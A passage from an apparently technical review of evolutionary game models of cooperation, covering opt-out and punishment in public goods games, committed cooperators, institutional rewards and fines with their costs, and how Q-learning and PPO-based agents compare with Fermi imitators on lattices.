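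Cooperators can spread in the middle of this cycle because groups are small while most players stay out. If only two players join, a contributor gets back 1.5 for the 1 she puts in, so she does better by contributing, whatever her partner does. Against a partner who is equally likely to contribute or free-ride, she earns 1.25 on average, while a free-rider earns 0.75. Once cooperators become common, more players join, groups grow back to five, and a contributor gets back only 0.6 for the 1 she puts in.

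Hauert and colleagues calculated that, in the limit of rare exploration, the population spends 13% of its time free-riding, 48% opting out and 39% cooperating in the long run. It spends the least time free-riding because it leaves that state at least three times as fast as either of the others. A lone abstainer takes over a population of free-riders with probability 0.25, compared with 0.07 for a lone cooperator among abstainers and 0.08 for a lone free-rider among cooperators.

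These figures come from a Moran process with moderate selection, but the cycle also occurs under the Fermi rule. At very large β, a lone abstainer always takes over a population of free-riders, and a lone free-rider always takes over a population of cooperators. A lone cooperator among abstainers earns the same as they do, so it is equally likely to disappear or to gain a second cooperator, after which cooperation spreads to everyone. The population therefore leaves the abstaining state half as fast as the other two, and spends 50% of its time abstaining, 25% cooperating and 25% free-riding. Without the option to abstain, it would spend almost all its time free-riding.

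Opting out lets imitators escape universal free-riding, but it doesn't produce lasting cooperation. Average income over the cycle is only about 1.26 in the Moran version (0.39 × 2 + 0.48 × 1) and exactly 1 in the Fermi version at very large β, the same as everyone would earn by staying at home. The escape also requires that people can leave the joint project. Hauert and colleagues give climate protection as an example of a project that nobody can leave, so the compulsory version of the game applies there.

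Cooperation lasts longer if some contributors also punish. Hauert and colleagues added a fourth strategy, punishers, who contribute and then pay 0.3 to fine each free-rider in their group 1. With all four strategies, the population spends 72% of its time with everyone punishing and another 14% with everyone contributing but not punishing. Free-riders cannot invade a population of punishers until non-punishing contributors have replaced the punishers. That happens only by luck, because both types earn the same when there is no one to fine, so a lone non-punisher takes over with a probability of only 0.01.

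If nobody can opt out, the punishers fail and the population spends almost all its time free-riding. A lone punisher among free-riders earns less than anyone else because she pays to fine all of them. But when most people have opted out, groups are small and she has few free-riders to fine. According to *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, abstainers are only a small part of the population in the long run in such models, but they are essential to sustaining cooperation.

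### Punishers and frequent exploration

Frequent exploration can make free-riding unprofitable even without abstainers. In the compulsory game with punishers, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.4 in a group of five with r = 3, while each punisher among her four groupmates fines her 1 if she free-rides. Free-riders therefore earn less than cooperators once punishers make up more than 10% of the population. If a share μ of updates are random choices among the three strategies, each strategy keeps a share of at least μ/3. An exploration rate above 30% therefore guarantees that free-riders earn less than cooperators.

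At μ = 0.5, a large population under the Fermi rule at very large β settles at 58% cooperators, 24% punishers and 18% free-riders. Non-punishing cooperators do best because only the punishers give up payoff to fine free-riders. Explorers keep the punishers from dying out but also keep supplying free-riders, so punishment continues to matter. Hauert and colleagues describe the same effect in their simulations, where punishers did well in the compulsory game only at large exploration rates.

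Part of this success comes from which strategies the modeller includes. Two of the three involve contributing, so players choosing at random would contribute two thirds of the time. Copying raises this from 67% to 82%, a smaller gain than a comparison with universal free-riding suggests. The proof of the one-half ceiling also does not apply here, because it assumes that exploration is equally likely to lead to contributing and free-riding.

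The model in *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) shows the same dependence on the exploration rate. Nearly everyone defects at low rates, while cooperators and punishers together form a majority at high ones. As the rate approaches 1, cooperators become less common again, and the three strategies approach equal shares. The best rate for cooperation is therefore below 1, where there is enough exploration to keep punishers present and enough copying for their fines to affect which strategy spreads.

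Results are more mixed for repeated games, in which players can respond to a partner's earlier moves. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) shows that, for some small sets of strategies, the cooperation rate in the rare-exploration limit goes to either 0 or 1 as the population grows, because the population spends most of its time playing a single strategy. More frequent exploration keeps several strategies present at once and can raise cooperation above what the limit predicts. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* reports that other researchers varied the exploration rate in such games and found no benefit at intermediate values. Many studies of repeated games assume that exploration is vanishingly rare, so they cannot detect whether more frequent exploration helps or hurts cooperation.

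Nearly all these models also use one fixed exploration rate for everyone. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* argues that a changing rate is more realistic, since an external shock can make people experiment more for a while, and examines what happens when exploration goes from strong to weak. In the running example, a burst of experimentation could raise cooperators to half the population within days. At β = 0.01, they would then have a 38% chance of taking over once exploration stopped, compared with 0.58% for a lone cooperator. At β = 0.1, their chance would be only 0.6%.

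## What kind of outside intervention works, and how much is needed?

An outside intervention in a population of defectors has to introduce cooperators and then either make them worth copying or keep them cooperating while others copy them. A reward has no effect while nobody cooperates to receive it, and cooperators introduced without support usually end up copying the defectors around them.

### Seeding cooperators once

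Suppose an outsider persuades some of the 100 defectors in the running example to cooperate and then leaves. At β = 0.1, the whole population ends up cooperating with probability 0.00007 if the outsider converts ten defectors, 0.006 with fifty and 0.36 with ninety. A better than even chance requires 94 converts at β = 0.1 and 63 at β = 0.01. At β = 1, even 99 converts will probably fail, because the one remaining defector takes over with probability 0.64. In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, seeding is therefore likely to work only if the outsider converts nearly everyone, unless selection is very weak.

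A coordination game needs less intervention. In the stag hunt from the section on selection intensity (R = 5, T = 2, P = 1, S = 0), cooperators earn more than defectors once there are more than 26 of them. At β = 1, a group of 35 cooperators takes over with probability 0.96, while a lone cooperator has practically no chance. Once everyone cooperates, cooperation holds without further help because a lone defector earns less than everyone else.

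On a lattice below the extinction threshold, the position of the players converted to cooperation matters more than their number, because compact blocks of cooperators tend to gain neighbours while isolated cooperators vanish. A group of cooperators that survives can grow into a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. Above the threshold, where the running example lies, the group dies out wherever the outsider places it.

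Converted players do better if they retaliate against defectors. Szabó, Antal and colleagues (2000), in *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, added tit-for-tat players, who cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Players copied a random neighbour only if that neighbour earned more, instead of using the Fermi rule. With only unconditional cooperators and defectors, defectors always won on lattices of one, two and three dimensions. But on a square lattice, a four-by-four block of tit-for-tat players is enough to eliminate defection. The four players at its centre always earn at least 2 from one another, whereas a defector who reaches them can exploit at most one neighbour and so earns at most b, which is less than 2.

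### Cooperators who never change

Committed cooperators, called zealots in this literature, keep cooperating whatever they earn and never copy other players, though other players can copy them. Cardillo and Masuda (2019) analysed zealots under the Fermi rule in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*.

Take z committed cooperators and i ordinary players who currently cooperate. A defector can copy any of the i + z, but only the i ordinary cooperators can switch back. Payoffs make a switch to defection exp(βs) times as likely as a switch to cooperation, where s = 1.02 is the payoff gap in the running example. The two flows balance when

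i = z / (exp(βs) − 1)

If this number exceeds the number of ordinary players, they all end up cooperating. For a total population of 100, that requires z to be at least 100 × (1 − exp(−βs)).

| β | Ordinary cooperators with 5 committed | Ordinary cooperators with 10 committed | Committed players needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | all 95 | all 90 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 47 | all 90 | 10 |
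| 1 | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically everyone |

Each committed player keeps about nine others cooperating at β = 0.1 but only about 0.5 at β = 1, where the intervention adds little cooperation beyond that of the committed players themselves.

Cardillo and Masuda find no critical mass in the well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation rises smoothly with z, but they do find one in the stag hunt. In the version they analyse, ordinary players jump to full cooperation at about 0.4 committed players per ordinary player when β = 10, and at about 0.08 when β = 1. In the snowdrift game under strong selection, adding committed cooperators reduces cooperation among ordinary players, who exploit them.

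The prisoner's dilemma can also have a critical mass on networks with hubs. In simulations with 1,000 players at β = 10, cooperation on scale-free networks rose sharply once about a quarter of the players were committed cooperators. Players in these simulations summed their payoffs over all their neighbours, and Cardillo and Masuda report that averaging payoffs instead changes the results on scale-free networks.

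Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, derived a condition for full cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma under a Moran-type rule. With y committed players for each ordinary one, everyone ends up cooperating when T ≤ 1 + y/w, where T is the temptation and w the selection intensity. At T = 1.5, this requires one committed player per 20 ordinary players when w = 0.1, and one per two when w = 1. The same reasoning under the Fermi rule gives T ≤ 1 + ln(1 + y)/β, which is almost identical when y is small. Masuda's simulations of the Fermi rule at β = 0.5 also agreed qualitatively. Committed players who cooperated only 90% of the time worked nearly as well as those who always cooperated.

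The starting state made no difference in Masuda's model, so players who always cooperate can move a population out of universal defection. Under the Fermi rule, even one is enough in principle. The others can always leave full defection by copying that player, but once everyone cooperates, there is no defector left to copy. At β = 0.1, with one committed cooperator, the population in the running example reaches full cooperation after about 6 million steps on average, or roughly 170 years if each player revises once a day.

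Whether cooperation lasts depends on when the committed players give up their commitment. If everyone already cooperates and nobody explores, nothing changes. If they give it up earlier, the effect is only a one-time increase in the number of cooperators. At β = 0.1, five committed players keep 47 others cooperating, but if the five become ordinary imitators at that point, the 52 cooperators have only a 0.7% chance of taking over. Until then, each committed player also earns 1.02 less than the defectors, and the model includes no reason for anyone to accept that.

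### Forcing players to cooperate

An authority might instead force random players to cooperate. In the model of Szabó, Antal and colleagues, a player revising their strategy cooperates with probability p and otherwise applies the copying rule. Their well-mixed approximation gives a cooperator share of p/(1 − p), so cooperation becomes universal only when the authority controls at least half of all revisions.

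Under the Fermi rule, less compulsion is enough because imitators resist it less. The share of cooperators settles at

p / ((1 − p) × tanh(βs/2))

and reaches 100% when this expression is at least 1. The running example needs p of about 5% at β = 0.1 and 32% at β = 1. As β grows without limit, the hyperbolic tangent approaches 1 and the expression becomes p/(1 − p) again.

Weak compulsion can reduce cooperation. Without compulsion, the large lattices with some tit-for-tat players ended up free of defectors. With it, the authority keeps turning tit-for-tat players into unconditional cooperators, whom defectors can exploit. On a one-dimensional chain, tit-for-tat disappeared at every positive p. Defectors also died out when p was below about 0.025, but they could survive when p was between that value and 0.233. Compulsion reliably eliminated them only above 0.233. The simulations in two and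 three dimensions also had a threshold below which compulsion reduced cooperation.

Stopping a weak programme of this kind leaves the population worse off than never starting it. By then the tit-for-tat players are gone, and under this copying rule defectors eliminate the remaining cooperators.

### Rewards large enough to reverse selection

A reward θ paid to every cooperator changes the payoff gap in the running example from −1.02 to θ − 1.02. Any smaller reward than 1.02 still leaves defectors ahead. At β = 0.1, with exploration rare and equally likely to produce either strategy, the results are:

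| Reward per cooperator | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone cooperators needed on average | Long-run share of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 250,000 | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | about 3,400 | 0.6% |
| 1.02 | 0.01 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | about 21 | 99.1% |
| 3 | 0.18 | about 6 | practically 100% |

A reward half the necessary size produces very little cooperation, but one 50% larger than necessary produces almost complete cooperation. If each player revises once a day and explores once in 10,000 revisions, a reward of 1.5 cuts the average wait for full cooperation from 137,000 years to about 12. Most of those 12 years are spent waiting for cooperators to appear, so an institution could shorten the wait by recruiting cooperators itself. Forty recruits arriving one after another would give about an 85% chance that at least one succeeds.

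A fine of the same size on every defector has the same effect on behaviour when both strategies are present, because the Fermi rule depends only on the payoff gap.

Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, invert the calculation. To keep the long-run share of cooperation at or above a target ω, the reward must satisfy

θ ≥ s + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β)

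The first term cancels the defectors' advantage, and the second is a margin that keeps chance from undoing the result. If the target is above one half, this margin shrinks as β rises, so populations under stronger selection need smaller rewards. Duong and Han write the opposite, and two later papers repeat their sentence, but the claim contradicts Duong and Han's own formula.

For general two-player games, Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, replace s with the defectors' average advantage over all mixtures. This works for the long-run share, but that can be a poor target. In the stag hunt above, cooperators earn more than defectors on average, so at β = 1 the formula gives a reward of zero. Yet the population would take more than three million years to leave universal defection on its own. A reward of just over 1.01,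 paid only while there are at most 26 cooperators, makes cooperators earn more than defectors at every step.

### What an institution pays

The institution pays each cooperator θ at every update step while both strategies are present. Duong and Han add up these payments from when a single explorer appears until everyone uses the same strategy again. They assume that the explorer is equally likely to be a cooperator among defectors or a defector among cooperators.

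When there are j cooperators, their number changes in a fraction j(N − j)/N² of steps, whatever the reward. The population therefore waits N²/(j(N − j)) steps for a change on average, and during that wait the institution pays θN²/(N − j). With θ = 1.5, that is about 150 when there is one cooperator and 15,000 when there is one defector left. Multiplying these amounts by the expected number of visits to each state gives

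expected cost = (N²θ/2) × f(x)/g(x), where x = β(θ − s)

g(x) = 1 + eˣ + … + e^{(N−1)x}

f(x) = (1 + eˣ) × [H × (1 + eˣ + … + e^{(N−2)x}) + e^{(N−1)x} × Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} e^{−jx}/j]

H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), which is 5.18 for N = 100. In the running example, a reward of 1.5 at β = 0.1 costs about 78,000 per contest. The model includes a payment at every step, and a population of 100 goes through 100 steps in the time each player takes to revise once, so an institution that pays once per revision period would spend about 780.

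At a fixed reward, β has a modest effect on the cost. It tends to N²θH as β goes to zero, or 77,700 for θ = 1.5, and to (N²θ/2)(1 + H), or 46,300, as β grows without limit. The larger effect comes through the reward that the institution has to offer. These are the smallest rewards that secure 99% cooperation in the running example:

| β | Smallest sufficient reward | Expected cost per contest |
|---|---|---|
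| 0.01 | 5.66 | 295,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 77,000 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 55,000 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 53,000 |

A larger reward can cost the institution less in total than the smallest sufficient one. Duong and Han prove that above a critical β, the cost rises with θ, then falls, then rises again. In their example with 50 players, b = 1.8 and c = 1, the critical value is about 3. In the running example at β = 10, raising the reward from 1.025 to 1.26 cuts the expected cost from 53,000 to about 42,000. With a reward barely above s, neither strategy has much of an advantage, so the population takes longer to settle on one and the institution pays for longer.

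Duong and Han also prove that fines are cheaper than rewards of the same size when θ is above s, and more expensive when it is below. Any target above one half requires θ above s, so fines are always cheaper for such targets. The difference is small in the running example with β = 0.1 and θ = 1.5, where fines cost about 76,000 and rewards about 78,000.

Rewards and fines differ more in cost once everyone cooperates, a state the calculation leaves out. An unconditional reward of 1.5 then costs 150 per step. With the exploration rate used above, a lone defector appears only every 20,000 steps, so the institution pays 3 million between one defector and the next, while a standing threat to fine defectors costs nothing. The institution can avoid this expense by rewarding cooperators only when a defector is present. This would not change the behaviour of Fermi imitators, because they respond to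 current payoffs and can't copy a defector who isn't there.

*Punishment Based on Public Benefit Fund Significantly Promotes Cooperation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2014) tested ways to divide fines among defectors. On a square lattice of 10,000 players with K = 0.1 (β = 10), the better-paid half paid taxes of 5% or 10%, and an authority fined a fraction 1 − p of defectors p × b each. Cooperation was highest when p was near one half. Fining 80% of defectors 0.2b worked better than fining 20% of them 0.8b, although the average fine is the same. This is probably because a modest payoff gap already decides nearly every comparison at β = 10, so most of a severe fine has little further effect. The model does not account for whether the taxes cover the fines. On a small-world network, where a few long-range links connect distant players, cooperation almost disappeared at high temptation.

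### When to pay

Han and Tran-Thanh (2018), in *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, asked whether an institution should stop paying once there are enough cooperators. In their scheme it pays θ to each cooperator while there are at most t of them. Their simulations use the running example's payoffs and population size. The condition for a long-run share ω is

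t × θ ≥ (N − 1)s + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/β

Suppose the institution pays each cooperator whenever there are t or fewer cooperators. To reach 99% cooperation at β = 0.1, the payment multiplied by t must be at least 147. The institution can therefore pay 5 with t = 30, or 40 with t = 4. Paying 1 can never produce even 50% cooperation, because t would have to be 101, which is too large for the population.

All these schemes achieve the target, but at very different cost:

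| Reward | Paid while cooperators number at most | Expected cost per contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.48 | 99 | 77,000 |
| 5 | 30 | 8.6 million |
| 40 | 4 | 380 million |
| 147 | 1 | 1.7 billion |

Paying only the first few cooperators keeps them from dying out, but cooperation must then spread through the rest of the population against selection. If the institution pays 40 to each cooperator only while there are at most four (t = 4), the population falls back to four cooperators well over 100,000 times before it reaches full cooperation by chance, and the institution pays 160 for each step at four cooperators. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* proves that when the institution pays only a lone cooperator (t = 1), a higher reward always costs more, so the smallest sufficient reward is the cheapest.

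Stopping slightly early saves money. With a reward of 5, paying up to the last defector costs 239,000 per contest, while stopping at 90 cooperators costs 174,000. The last few conversions are the most expensive because nearly everyone receives the reward during the wait for a defector to be drawn. Han and Tran-Thanh likewise find that cooperators no longer need help once they make up roughly 90% of the population. At β = 1, however, the best policy in their simulations was never to stop early, since converting even the last few defectors without the reward is then very hard.

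The comparison holds the reward fixed. If the institution can also choose the reward, paying 1.48 throughout is cheaper than paying 5 and stopping at the best time.

### Cost, cooperation or welfare

The cheapest scheme may not be the best for the population. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) defines social welfare as the population's total payoff minus the institution's spending. In the running example, each cooperator adds b − c = 1 to the total. A reward that reaches cooperators in full doesn't change welfare, because their gain equals the institution's spending. If only 80% of the money arrives, delivering a reward of 1.5 costs 1.875, so each rewarded cooperator adds 0.625 instead of 1. A fine reduces welfare by both the defector's loss and the cost of imposing it.

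*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) finds that the reward that maximises welfare usually differs from the one that minimises cost. For a pure transfer, there is a single best reward, about 1.4 in the running example at β = 0.1.

That optimum has a serious problem because the measure adds up welfare only over the steps in which both strategies are present. A longer contest therefore raises the total, while the thousands of steps of full cooperation that may follow are left out. If each unit of spending raises payoffs by more than one unit, the measure also favours ever larger rewards. Average welfare over time, including periods when everyone uses the same strategy, would be a better guide to policy.

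### After the payments stop

If players change strategy only by imitation, an institution can stop paying for incentives as soon as everyone cooperates. Players can copy only strategies that someone is using, so defection cannot return, just as cooperation could not arise when everyone defected.

Exploration removes that protection. If the institution withdraws completely, the payoff gap returns to −1.02 and the long-run share of cooperation at β = 0.1 falls back to 0.004%. At the rates used above, the fall takes less than six years on average at β = 0.1 and less than a year at β = 1. Withdrawing before the last defector has gone is riskier. At β = 0.1, 99 cooperators have a 90% chance of taking over the population, and 90 have a 36% chance. Han and Tran-Thanh therefore treat interference as something an institution has to repeat.

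Payments can end for good once cooperation sustains itself, which in the stag hunt happens when cooperators are safely past the tipping point. *Cooperation in changing environments* (2013) describes simulations of a prisoner's dilemma on networks in which the temptation to defect slowly rose or fell. At the same temptation, the level of cooperation could differ depending on the direction of change, so a temporary improvement in payoffs might leave a lasting gain. On random networks, this effect depended heavily on how far the temptation moved. The model uses a replicator-type copying rule instead of the Fermi rule.

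## Do learning agents escape where imitators cannot?

Learning agents can leave universal defection because they judge a strategy by its effect on their own payoff, so they can try one that nobody around them uses. In most of the models below, whether they keep cooperating depends on whether cooperating raises their own payoff.

### Introspection and aspiration

Foster and colleagues compare imitation with two rules under which a player ignores everyone else's payoff. Under introspection, a randomly chosen player picks a strategy it isn't using, works out what it would earn by switching while everyone else stays put, and switches with probability

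1 / (1 + exp(−β × (payoff after switching − current payoff)))

This is the Fermi function applied to a different comparison. With only two strategies it gives the same probabilities as Blume's rule.

In a public goods game with a single group of N players, switching from free-riding to contributing 1 changes a player's payoff by r/N − 1, whatever the others do. Learning agents therefore contribute more than half the time exactly when r is above N. With five players and r = 4, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.2, and at β = 1 learning agents contribute 45% of the time. Fermi imitators who rarely explore contribute only 1.8% of the time in the same group, because they respond to the payoff gap between free-riders and contributors, which is always 1, five times what a player loses by contributing.

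Under aspiration, a player compares its payoff with a target A and switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (A − current payoff)))

A player probably switches strategy if their payoff is below the target and probably stays if it is above. The rule does not indicate which strategy is better. If everyone defects in the donation game, all earn 0, so with a target of 1 and β = 1 each defector who revises switches with probability 0.73. With a target of −1 and β = 10, the probability is only 0.00005. Aspiration therefore gets a population out of universal defection only if players' targets are higher than the payoff from universal defection.

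In a large well-mixed population with b = 2, c = 1 and a target of 1, the share of cooperators settles at about 42% at β = 1 and 44% at β = 10. Strong selection does little harm to cooperation because defectors earn more than 1 only when over half the population cooperates, and below that point they keep switching. With a target of 0.2, defectors meet their target at a much lower level of cooperation, and the share at β = 10 falls to 17%.

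Foster and colleagues tested both rules on the parameter sweep in which no imitating population exceeded 50% cooperation. Under each rule, none of the settings with r below the group size produced more than 50% cooperation, but 90% of those with r above it did. The remaining 10% are probably those with β = 0, one of the ten values in the sweep, where every switch has probability one half and cooperation stays at exactly 50%.

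Even when players contribute more than half the time, the margin can be very small. In simulations with r at 1.3 times the group size, introspective players stayed clearly above one half in groups of up to 100, but the margin for aspiring players shrank as the group grew. In the group of 100, aspiring players had a target payoff of 140. When half the players contribute, a free-rider earns about 130 and a contributor slightly less, so both fall well short of the target and nearly always switch. A player would earn more by contributing, but this gain hardly affects the decision to switch.

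### Q-learning

Introspection requires a player to know the payoff of a strategy it isn't using. Q-learning needs only the payoffs the player has actually received. Each player keeps a table with a score, Q, for each action in each situation it can distinguish. It usually takes the action with the higher score, and with a small probability it picks one at random. After each round it updates the score of the action it took:

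new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + γ × best score in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest round counts relative to past experience, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count.

A Q-learner can try cooperating without ever having seen a cooperator. Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, everyone defects, and a player's scores are 0.6 for defecting and 0.5 for cooperating. Defecting gives a payoff of 0, so its score shrinks by 1% per round. After 19 rounds it drops below 0.5, and the player cooperates. Cooperating among defectors gives a negative payoff, which lowers its score too. An isolated learner eventually gives up cooperating, but if its neighbours try it at the same time, the payoff can be high enough to keep the score for cooperating competitive.

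Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, used these values of α and γ on a square lattice of 10,000 players in groups of five. Each player could tell whether its four neighbours included more cooperators than defectors, fewer, or equal numbers. From a random start, cooperation survived once r exceeded about 3.29, compared with 4.59 for Fermi imitators in the same study. Just above these thresholds, cooperators formed clusters among the imitators but were scattered across the lattice among the Q-learners. Individual Q-learners switched between cooperating and defecting as their scores for the two actions repeatedly overtook each other.

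Q-learners sustain cooperation only if they weigh past experience heavily and care about future rewards. In the same model, cooperation disappeared when the learning rate α was large or the discount factor γ was small. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe the same pattern in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is strongest when α is small and γ is large.

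Giving Q-learners the option to stay out for a safe income of 1 lowered the threshold further, to about 2.02. Under the imitation rules, this option produces a cycle of cooperating, free-riding and opting out. Among the Q-learners, cooperators and abstainers instead coexisted, with few defectors. Between about 2.13 and 2.50, however, raising r reduced cooperation. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to players who wavered between defecting and opting out, which made their neighbours' surroundings less predictable.

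### PPO on a lattice

PPO is a policy-gradient method. It adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and keeps no table of scores. In the lattice experiments, a neural network takes in a player's current strategy, the number of cooperators around it and the share of cooperators on the whole lattice, and outputs a probability of cooperating. A critic estimates the payoff to expect from that position.

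After each round, the algorithm compares each player's result with the critic's estimate and makes an action more likely if the result was better than expected. It limits how far one update can usefully change an action's probability, typically to within about 20% of its previous value. A small bonus for randomness keeps the network trying both actions.

In the MAPPO-LCR experiments, Yang and colleagues let all 40,000 players on a 200 × 200 lattice share one such network, so the population is closer to a single learner than to 40,000 separate ones. This probably contributes to the abrupt outcomes, in which nearly everyone ends up doing the same thing.

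On this lattice, a player who contributes to all five of her groups changes her own payoff by r − 5. In 50 runs at each value of r, plain PPO players practically always defected below r = 5 and always cooperated above it. At exactly 5, cooperation averaged a little under one half. MAPPO, a variant whose critic observes the whole lattice, switched at the same point. PPO players therefore behave much like introspective players at a high β.

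The amount of exploration can move this threshold. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, gave PPO players the average strategy of their neighbours as an extra input and found the usual switch to cooperation near r = 5. When they raised the bonus for randomness to five times its normal strength, cooperation appeared at r = 4.6, and at ten times it appeared at 4.5. In the MAPPO experiments, a large bonus also slowed convergence to full cooperation above r = 5, because players kept trying defection.

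### Starting from all defectors

Researchers have tested five versions of these learners on a lattice where every player starts as a defector. Four are PPO-ACT, MAPPO-LCR, TUC-PPO and LMFPPO-UBP. The fifth, *GRPO-GCC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), adapts a training method first used to improve mathematical reasoning in language models. Zhaoqilin Yang of Guizhou University is an author of all five papers, so they are not independent.

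| Version | Addition to plain learning | Result from the all-defector start |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-ACT | 1,000 iterations of pretraining at r = 5.0 | r = 4.8: full cooperation within 10 iterations |
| MAPPO-LCR | 0.75 for each cooperator in the player's own group, itself included | r = 4.7: full cooperation before iteration 90; r = 4.1: full defection |
| TUC-PPO | a "team" reward that only cooperators receive, plus a minimum for its average | r = 3.5: full cooperation within 40 iterations; r = 3.0: a rise to about 50%, then collapse |
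| LMFPPO-UBP | a fine of 0.5 on defectors for each cooperating neighbour | r = 4.5: full cooperation within 30 iterations; r = 4.0: a peak of about 55%, then collapse |
| GRPO-GCC | a bonus for cooperators, largest when half the lattice cooperates | r = 4.6: about 98% cooperation within 50 iterations |

Fermi imitators without exploration would stay at zero cooperation in all these tests, but this comparison is a poor measure of whether the learners can escape. The all-defector start describes only what the players did before the experiment began. As noted earlier for TUC-PPO, an untrained network chooses almost at random, so a large share of players cooperate in the first round. In the MAPPO-LCR paper, Yang and colleagues attribute the first cooperators to random initialisation of the network.

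A fair comparison would let each imitator choose at random whether to cooperate in the first round, then have them copy one another. Imitators on a lattice can sustain cooperation from such a random start. A small, continuing rate of exploration would also supply cooperators, but the Fermi baselines in these comparisons include no exploration.

A population of learners would be stuck if its trained networks defected with near certainty. To test whether it could escape, one would train the networks at a low r until cooperation disappeared, then raise r and see whether cooperation returned. The all-defector tests do not do this, and PPO-ACT does the reverse, since its network is trained before the test under conditions where cooperating does not lower an agent's own payoff.

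### What the additions do

The added rewards explain much of where each version succeeds. Under MAPPO-LCR, a player who cooperates raises her own reward by 0.75 because she counts among her group's cooperators. Contributing therefore increases her total reward once r exceeds 4.25, instead of 5, even if nobody else contributes. In 50 runs at each value, every population defected at r = 4.3 and cooperated at r = 4.4. The two all-defector tests, at r = 4.1 and 4.7, were on either side of this switch. At 4.7 the learners left universal defection because the added reward made contributing better than defecting even for the first cooperator.

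The fine in LMFPPO-UBP gives no player a reason to cooperate first, because when everybody defects, nobody has a cooperating neighbour and nobody is fined. At r = 4.5, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 before fines, so it is the better choice only for a player with more than one cooperating neighbour. If the network cooperates at random, each player has two on average. Had only a few players cooperated at first, defecting would have remained the better choice for nearly everyone, despite the fine.

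TUC-PPO has the same gap. At r = 3.5, a lone contributor loses 1.5 in the game and also gets a team reward of −0.3, while a defector's team reward is 0. If two of her neighbours contribute, her team reward becomes 1.1. The GRPO-GCC bonus multiplies a cooperator's payoff by up to 1.25 when half the lattice cooperates, but has no effect when nobody does. These rewards help cooperation grow once a substantial minority cooperates, and the random first round provides that minority.

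PPO-ACT uses pretraining in place of a reward. The network is pretrained at r = 5.0, where contributing doesn't lower a player's payoff, so it can learn to contribute. When Yang and colleagues then reset every player to defection and lowered r to 4.8, half the players cooperated at the first iteration. They also ran tests that began with cooperators on half the lattice. At r = 4.0, where contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1 per round, cooperation stayed at 100% from the second iteration onward. At r = 3.0, it held for four iterations and had vanished by iteration 27.

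A likely reason is that a network that cooperates with near certainty almost never tries defecting, so it collects almost no evidence that defecting would pay more. The paper's sensitivity test supports this explanation, since a larger bonus for randomness after pretraining made cooperation harder to reach. If the explanation is right, PPO-ACT replaces a population stuck in defection with one stuck in cooperation. That is better for the players, but it doesn't show that they have found a reason to cooperate.

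Single runs also make some versions look more reliable than they are. Each PPO-ACT or TUC-PPO run ends at either 0% or 100% cooperation, so we can work out how many of the 50 runs succeeded from the reported confidence intervals. PPO-ACT reached cooperation in about 43 runs at r = 4.8, 20 at r = 3.2 and 31 at r = 3.0. Success was more common at r = 3.0 than at r = 3.2, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on what the network happened to learn during pretraining.

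Yang and colleagues show TUC-PPO reaching full cooperation at r = 3.3, but only about six of their 50 runs did so at that value, compared with about 43 at r = 3.5. The text of the GRPO-GCC paper reports more than 80% cooperation from r = 3.6 upwards, which contradicts the paper's own intervals, where the average at r = 3.6 is between 5% and 22%.

### Starting from a mixture

When cooperators already exist, imitators often do better than plain learners. In these experiments, defectors start on one half of the lattice and cooperators on the other. The learners in the last column have no added reward or pretraining.

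| r | Fermi imitators | Q-learners | Plain PPO or a close variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0% | below 40% | 0% |
| 4.0 | about 57% | about 42% | 0% |
| 4.3 | about 68% | about 45% | 0% |
| 4.4 | about 76% | slightly below 50% | 0% |
| 6.0 | 100% | below 60% | 100% |

The figures are final shares of cooperators from the PPO-ACT, TUC-PPO, LMFPPO-UBP and MAPPO-LCR papers. At r = 4.4, plain MAPPO eliminated cooperation in about 100 iterations, while the Fermi population settled into large areas of cooperators separated by thin strands of defectors. Fermi imitators sustained some cooperation from about r = 3.7 and reached full cooperation from about r = 5.1. With its added reward, MAPPO-LCR did better than the imitators at r = 4.4, reaching full cooperation. At r = 4.1 it collapsed to full defection, although the table suggests that imitators would have kept a majority cooperating.

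Clustering gives imitators their advantage because it lets contributing spread even though any one contributor would earn more by stopping. A PPO player learns how its own choice affects its own payoff, and that effect is r − 5 whether or not it is in a cluster, so clusters give it no reason to cooperate. Imitators compare their payoffs with others', which makes them underrate contributing when everyone shares one pot and overrate it at the edge of a cluster.

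### Why one study has a higher Fermi threshold

Zheng and colleagues put the Fermi threshold at r ≈ 4.59, far above the 3.7 in the PPO papers, although both used square lattices and groups of five. The most likely reason is that they count payoffs differently. The PPO papers add up a player's earnings from all five groups it belongs to. Zheng and colleagues state that they count only the group centred on the player for their Q-learners, and the high threshold suggests that they did the same for their imitators.

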